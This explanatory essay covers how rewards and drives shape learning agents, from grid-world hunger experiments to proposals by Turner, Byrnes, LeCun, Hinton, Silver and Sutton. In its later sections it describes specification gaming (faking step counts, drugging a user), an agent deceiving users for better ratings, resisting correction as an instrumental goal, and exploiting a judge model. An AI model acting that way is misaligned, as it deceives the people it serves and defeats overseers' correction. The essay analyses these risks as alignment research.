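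### Hunger and thirst on a grid

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguished reward from *fitness*. Fitness is a score for an agent's whole life, like the number of offspring an animal leaves, and the agent does not learn from it directly. It learns only from reward, which it gets at each step. They defined the best reward function as

r* = the r that gives the highest average F(h)

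where r is a rule for giving rewards, h is everything that happens to an agent that learns from r, and F is the rule that scores this history for fitness. The average covers all the environments in which the agent might have to live.

They tested the idea on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner had food and another had water, in locations that stayed fixed during an agent's life but varied between lives. An agent could move, eat or drink. Eating relieved its hunger for one step, while drinking relieved its thirst until it returned, which had a 10 per cent chance of happening at each later step. Each step without hunger added 1 to the agent's fitness. Drinking did not itself add fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat.

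The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned one number to every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Each agent lived for 75,000 steps. The obvious function, which gave a positive reward for relieving hunger and zero for everything else, did very badly. The best one gave −0.05 for a step when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so it punished thirst even though thirst did not count towards fitness.

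The penalty for thirst helped because it let the agent learn straight away that drinking was worthwhile. Without it, the agent had to drink by chance, reach the food before its thirst returned, eat, and then gradually connect the meal with the drink. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone included this penalty. But the penalty had to be about the right size. If it was too large, agents stayed near the water and did not eat often enough.

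This is a good model of what Sutherland said heredity does. The search built in a drive for water because water helped agents in every environment, and each agent then learned where the water was. The example also shows how a drive's goal can differ from the result it serves.

In a second experiment, the food was in two boxes. An agent had to open a box and eat at once, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions made a half-open box less unpleasant than a closed one, so agents spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they had already learned to open the boxes. Harlow's monkeys, which opened latches without any outside reward, may have inherited a similar internal reward, which need not have corresponded to any shortage in their bodies.

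Natural selection did this kind of search for animals, and engineers usually do it for machines. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) concludes that a full theory of goals would need a theory of the evolution that produces them. *R²E* (2026) automates the engineer's part. A language model takes the two best reward functions found so far, combines their components and makes small changes. The model's instructions require every component to correspond to a clear behaviour, such as avoiding collisions. The best reward on the grid might have failed that requirement, because it gave an agent that had just eaten 1.0 if it was thirsty but only 0.5 if it was not. Those states were so rare that these values probably had little effect.

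### Thirty experts and the same grid

People do not seem to be good at designing rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent for the hungry-thirsty task. Participants could choose the reward and the learning method, and the ten best would earn a bonus. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the final reward functions encoded the task correctly, meaning that a perfect learner would eat as often as possible. Only 47 per cent did when the food and water were in opposite corners.

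One participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for having only one of the two problems, and −0.05 for having both. This looks sensible. But suppose the food is nine steps from the water. Thirst returns after about ten steps on average, so a typical trip allows one meal. Leaving discounting aside, the rewards come to this:

| | Best reward in the 2009 search | Participant's reward |
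|---|---|---|
| Nine steps to the food, hungry | −0.09 | 4.5 |
| One meal | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Nine steps back, hungry and thirsty | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Total for the trip | −0.04 | 5.05 |
| Staying at the water for 19 steps | −0.19 | 9.5 |

Under the participant's reward, the agent should stay at the water and never eat. If the food were three steps away, the same reward would work well, because a 13-step trip with seven meals would earn 8.35, compared with 6.5 for staying. The participant could have tested the reward on an easy layout and noticed nothing wrong.

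Most participants made this kind of mistake by ranking the four states from best to worst and giving each a number, without considering what an agent would do to collect the highest total. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up. Nearly all participants also rewarded something besides eating, although every available learning method could have worked with a reward for eating alone.

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward function can work well for one learner and badly for another. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did with them, once when a reward one step away counted for 99 per cent of an immediate one and once when it counted for 80 per cent. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. So whether a drive is good depends on the learner that has it, and a designer who improves the learner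 may have to choose the drive again.

Most of the participants were students, and they had only an hour. A company could spend months on a reward and test it far more thoroughly. But its task would be much harder, because on the grid everyone agreed on what counted as success and the computer could measure it.

### Pointing at a concept that does not exist yet

The agents on the grid also had the advantage of receiving direct signals of hunger and thirst from their program, so a reward could refer to these states. A designer who wants a machine to care about people's welfare has to attach the reward to the machine's idea of welfare, which has not formed when training begins. This difficulty is often called the *pointing problem*.

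The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that evolution faced the same problem as AI engineers. Engineers who want an AI to value trees can expect it to learn what a tree is, but they cannot know in advance which of its millions of connections will represent trees, so they cannot write a reward that refers to those connections. A person also learns the idea of death, and genes do not fix where in the brain it will be represented. Turner concluded that genes cannot build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening.

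Genes can, however, connect a circuit to the senses, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eyes or tongue are in predictable places. Turner's example is a detector for cute faces that triggers a reward. On this view, the drives on Sutherland's list are easy to explain. Hunger, thirst, pain and a sodium-deprived rat's attraction to the taste of salt all depend on signals that arrive at known places in the brain. Caring about one's family or wanting to be respected would need another explanation.

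People who are blind from birth care about others, even though their brains develop very different functional areas. Turner cites them against the possible reply that genes could specify a concept's location because concepts develop in roughly the same place in everyone. In a blind person's brain, a circuit wired to the usual location for the concept of a person would probably miss it.

Turner put the chance that genes can reach several interesting kinds of thought at 4 per cent, then 8, then 3. Turner made the last change partly because old research had traced a chick's pecking to movements it makes inside the egg. These numbers are one person's opinion, and some replies to the post are fairly convincing. One commenter pointed out that animals controlled their bodies long before they had large brains. Evolution could connect new learning to these older systems through bodily signals, without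 having to find the learned concepts. Another suggested that genes need only supply a rough detector that picks out the right thing at the right age, and that learning then refines the detector. Newly hatched geese, for example, follow the first large moving thing they see. That is usually their mother, but Konrad Lorenz got them to follow him.

An engineer also has a method that genes may lack. After training a network, she can show it pictures of trees and look for the parts that respond most strongly. This could solve the problem for trees, but those parts might respond to pictures of trees, or to green things, rather than to trees themselves, and a machine that valued what they detect would then have the wrong goal.

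### Byrnes's steering system

Long before this debate, Pugh (1979) argued in *Values and the Theory of Motivation* that people inherit a system that produces signals such as hunger, pain and shame, not the motivations themselves. They acquire particular motivations by learning what brings these signals on. Hunger is fairly easy to explain, but shame is harder because something in the brain has to recognise that other people disapprove.

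Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, tries to explain how this could work in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He divides the brain into two systems. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify in detail. It supplies the rewards that train the learning subsystem. Hawkins divided the brain in a similar way, but Byrnes is more interested in how the old part trains the new one.

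Fear of spiders is his simplest example. A circuit in the brainstem responds to small things that scuttle, triggers alarm, and makes the person pay attention to what she is looking at. A separate part of the brain learns to predict the alarm from what she is thinking at the time. After she has seen a few spiders, the word "spider" is enough to make her nervous, even though her genes contained nothing about the word, or even about spiders as a biologist would define them.

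Byrnes thinks compassion could develop from similar parts. Suppose Maria sees her friend Tom burn his hand on a pan.

1. An inborn detector responds to Tom's face or voice and switches on a signal that means, roughly, "this is about a person".
2. The signal turns Maria's attention to Tom and, for a fraction of a second, away from the feelings in her own body.
3. Her cortex has learned what a burn is like, and what someone who has just been burned looks like. With her own feelings out of the way, the feeling that best fits what she sees is pain.
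4. Throughout her life, another part of her brain has learned to report displeasure to the steering subsystem when she feels pain herself. It now reports displeasure again.
5. The signal for a person is still on, so the steering subsystem treats this as Tom's displeasure and not as hers.
6. The steering subsystem also keeps track of whether she regards Tom as a friend or an enemy. Because he is a friend, his displeasure becomes unpleasant for her, and she wants to help.

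Her genes have to supply only a detector for people and a signal for her own displeasure. Learning connects the two, so the genes don't have to locate the concept of a burn. If Tom were an enemy, the last step would be reversed, and she would enjoy seeing him hurt. Her response would also be stronger if he mattered a great deal to her, as a boss might.

Byrnes argues that the same circuit makes people want to be liked. Maria's circuit responds strongly when Tom makes eye contact or starts a conversation with her, and at those moments he is usually thinking about her. She therefore learns to want him to be pleased with her, as well as wanting him to be happy.

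This answer to Turner is ingenious but mostly a hypothesis. Betley and colleagues could switch hunger on and off in a mouse because they knew which cells to control. Nobody has found the cells that would switch compassion from friend to enemy, and Byrnes can only guess where they are. He is confident about the division into two systems, but describes the specific social circuits as speculative and oversimplified at best. The paper was still a preprint in May 2026.

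Byrnes wants to understand these instincts so that engineers can build something similar into AI. In *Reward Function Design* he treats them as evidence that a reward function can produce agents that are not ruthless. But people with these instincts also start wars, and an engineer who copied the whole circuit would copy spite too. Leaving out the switch for enemies might not be enough. Byrnes thinks that people who react mainly when someone addresses them end up wanting admiration more than they care about others. If so, an AI that interacted with people only when they spoke to it might learn to flatter them.

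### LeCun's fixed cost

LeCun and Zador argued that AI would have no survival instinct unless someone built one in. LeCun proposed what to build in with his 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", which describes a machine that predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the ones with the lowest cost. Part of the cost, the *intrinsic cost*, measures the machine's discomfort at each moment, much as pain and hunger do in animals. Designers would write it, and learning could not change it. A second part, the *critic*, would learn to predict future discomfort.

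LeCun later described hard-wired guardrails that would apply to everything such a machine did. A household robot might have one that stops it from waving its arm while holding a knife near people. The machine would have to stay within these limits when planning any task its owner gave it. This would be safer than relying on the robot to learn about knives from experience.

However, a designer cannot list every danger. A rule about knives does not cover scissors, hot oil, or a ladder that a child is about to climb. A broader rule, such as "do not hurt people", covers all of these, but the robot then has to learn what hurting someone involves, and the designer has to attach the rule to that learned idea. LeCun's fixed cost is therefore subject to the pointing problem when a short list of rules is no longer useful.

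The critic would have to fill the gaps, and the critic is not fixed. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes uses addictive drugs to show why this matters. Taking one would be rewarding, but many people avoid them because they have learned to expect a bad outcome. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that stops the drug from feeling good. They have used learned judgement to overrule an inborn reward and then to change it. We may admire this in people, but a designer would not want a robot to overrule and change its guardrails.

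LeCun's 2022 paper proposed a design but reported no experiments. He has since left Meta and founded a company to build machines that plan with a learned model of the world. The company's results may show whether the rest of the design works, but building such a model would not by itself settle what the guardrails should contain.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton made a much less technical proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said that the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He argued that AI will become more intelligent than people, so developers should try to give it something like maternal instincts. He admitted that he did not know how to do this.

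LeCun replied that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of his own. He suggested empathy and submission to humans as two of the main guardrails, and compared these to the instincts evolution gave animals. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's comparison and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who briefly headed OpenAI in 2023, preferred building cooperative relationships between people and AI over trying to instil human values.

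Li's objection seems to be the most serious. A good mother takes away the scissors and sets bedtime even when her baby objects, because she knows better. A machine that felt the same way about adults might be devoted to them and still refuse to let them make their own decisions. Adding submission, as LeCun does, would prevent this only by creating a conflict. If a man asks his robot for a third bottle of whisky, empathy would lead it to refuse and submission would lead it to obey, so somebody has to decide in advance which takes priority.

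Maternal care also depends on cues that can mislead. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick's open mouth and begging calls trigger the same response as the warbler's own young. The instinct works well enough for warblers on average. A very capable machine that looked after whatever produced the right cues could do much more damage before anyone corrected it.

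Byrnes tries to supply the kind of mechanism Hinton left out by describing a circuit for compassion. The circuit is not specifically maternal, though, and so far he has described it as part of a brain, not as a program anyone could run.

### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect future AI to learn mainly from the results of its own actions instead of from human writing. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, which learned this way from games. Outside a game, such a system needs another source of reward, and Silver and Sutton suggest things people can already measure, such as exam results, profits, energy use or hunger.

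They do not want a machine to pursue one of these for ever. A user would state a goal, and a neural network would choose which measurements to reward. If the goal was to get fitter, the network might combine the user's heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. The user could then say how satisfied she was, and the network would adjust the combination. Learning would therefore happen at two levels. The agent would learn to improve the measurements, while the network learned which measurements satisfied the user.

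Byrnes objects that every measurement on the list can improve when the thing it is supposed to measure does not. Suppose a woman's reward network counts her steps. With good advice she might walk 8,000 steps a day, but an agent that attached her tracker to a paint shaker could record 50,000. It could also increase her steps by forcing her to exercise, or her hours of sleep by drugging her. Researchers call such behavior *specification gaming*, and Olds's rats did something similar with their lever.

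The obvious answer is that the woman would complain and the network would stop counting shaken steps. In a podcast, Silver made a similar point about the story of a machine that covers the world in paperclips. He said that a machine that paid attention to people's distress would change course as soon as the paperclips began to upset them. He added that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

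Byrnes replies that her satisfaction is another measurement. An agent can raise it by improving her life, or by deceiving her or pressuring her to give a good rating. If every combination of measurements leads a powerful agent to behave badly, choosing cleverly between them will not help. He accepts that engineers can fix most such problems today by switching a system off and changing its reward. He expects this to stop working once a system can foresee the correction and plan around it, since self-preservation can be an instrumental goal.

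The argument is strongest for a system that plans years ahead and can act freely in the world. An agent whose reward covered only the next hour would have much less reason to take over a gym. Byrnes agrees that such a short horizon might help, but says it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He has not shown that every possible reward would fail, and he thinks a solution probably exists. His narrower claim is that Silver and Sutton have not provided one, which is hard to dispute from the few paragraphs they wrote on the subject.

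Investors have now put a great deal of money into this proposal. Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build a superintelligence that never stops learning, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. By April 2026 it had raised $1.1 billion and was valued at $5.1 billion (Exame's *Quem é David Silver*, 2026), although it had no established product. In September, Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reported that the company had hired veterans of DeepMind and other firms. Sutton has founded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital.

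### Drives that can be satisfied

The Estonian researcher Roland Pihlakas blames many of these dangers on goals that have no upper limit. An agent whose goal is to get as many steps as possible can always gain by getting more. An animal stops drinking when it has had enough, and too much water is bad for it. Pihlakas and his colleagues therefore want AI to have several objectives at once, each with a target that the AI can overshoot, like the set points in Keramati and Gutkin's theory.

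Imagine a robot that gives painkillers to a patient whose pain is 5 and should be 0, and whose alertness is 10 and should stay there. Each dose lowers both by 4, though neither can go below 0. By the straight-line rule, the first dose reduces the distance from the ideal from 5 to √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1, so the robot should give it. A second dose would end her pain but lower her alertness to 2, which would increase the distance to 8, so the robot should stop after one. A robot designed only to reduce pain would give the second dose.

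The flaw in this idea is that when two drives conflict, the scales and weights decide which one wins. In the same example, suppose the hospital measures alertness from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10. The first dose now lowers it by 40, which increases the distance from 5 to about 40, so the robot should leave the patient in pain even though her condition is the same. Booth's participants were not good at choosing four numbers even for a task with only food and water. Limiting each drive does not remove this difficulty, nor does it stop an agent from collecting resources to make sure that it stays on target.

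In 2024 Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö published a set of simulated environments for testing such objectives. In 2025, in a project called BioBlue, Pihlakas and other colleagues tested language models on simple text versions of these environments. The models had to keep one or more quantities near a target over a long series of steps, or balance several objectives. They often did well at first, and in some trials they succeeded until the end. In others they later began to increase a quantity without limit, or to pursue one objective and ignore the rest, and they usually did not recover.

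These results show that telling a model to keep something in balance does not reliably make it do so. They are weaker evidence about Pihlakas's proposal, because the models were given their targets as instructions and had not learned from a reward with set points. An agent trained with such a reward might be steadier. The failures suggest that tests should be long, since many of these models would have appeared safe in a short one.

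### Principles in words

Developers of language models have mostly instead written down how a model should behave and trained it to follow the text. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI organised its principles under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed guidance on style, because it expects more capable models to need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover.

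None of these values is a drive like thirst, but they serve some of the purposes that LeCun and Hinton want drives to serve. They have a large advantage because a language model has usually learned what people mean by "harm" before anyone trains it to avoid harm. A principle can therefore use the word without anyone having to find where the model represents the concept. A principle about harm also covers scissors and hot oil without mentioning them.

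Training can still go wrong, because a person or a model has to judge whether each answer follows the principles. If the judge is a model, the model being trained may learn to give answers that the judge rates highly instead of answers that avoid harm. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects such problems to become much worse in systems that depend more on reinforcement learning, because their rewards will be written in code rather than ordinary language. The difference may be smaller than he suggests, since a reward program can use a language model as the judge. He would answer that an agent can then learn to exploit the language model's mistakes.

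Written principles also depend on the human text that Silver wants to do without. A system that had learned only from its own experience might understand the physical world very well but have no concept matching the word "harm". Its designers would need another way to tell it what to avoid.
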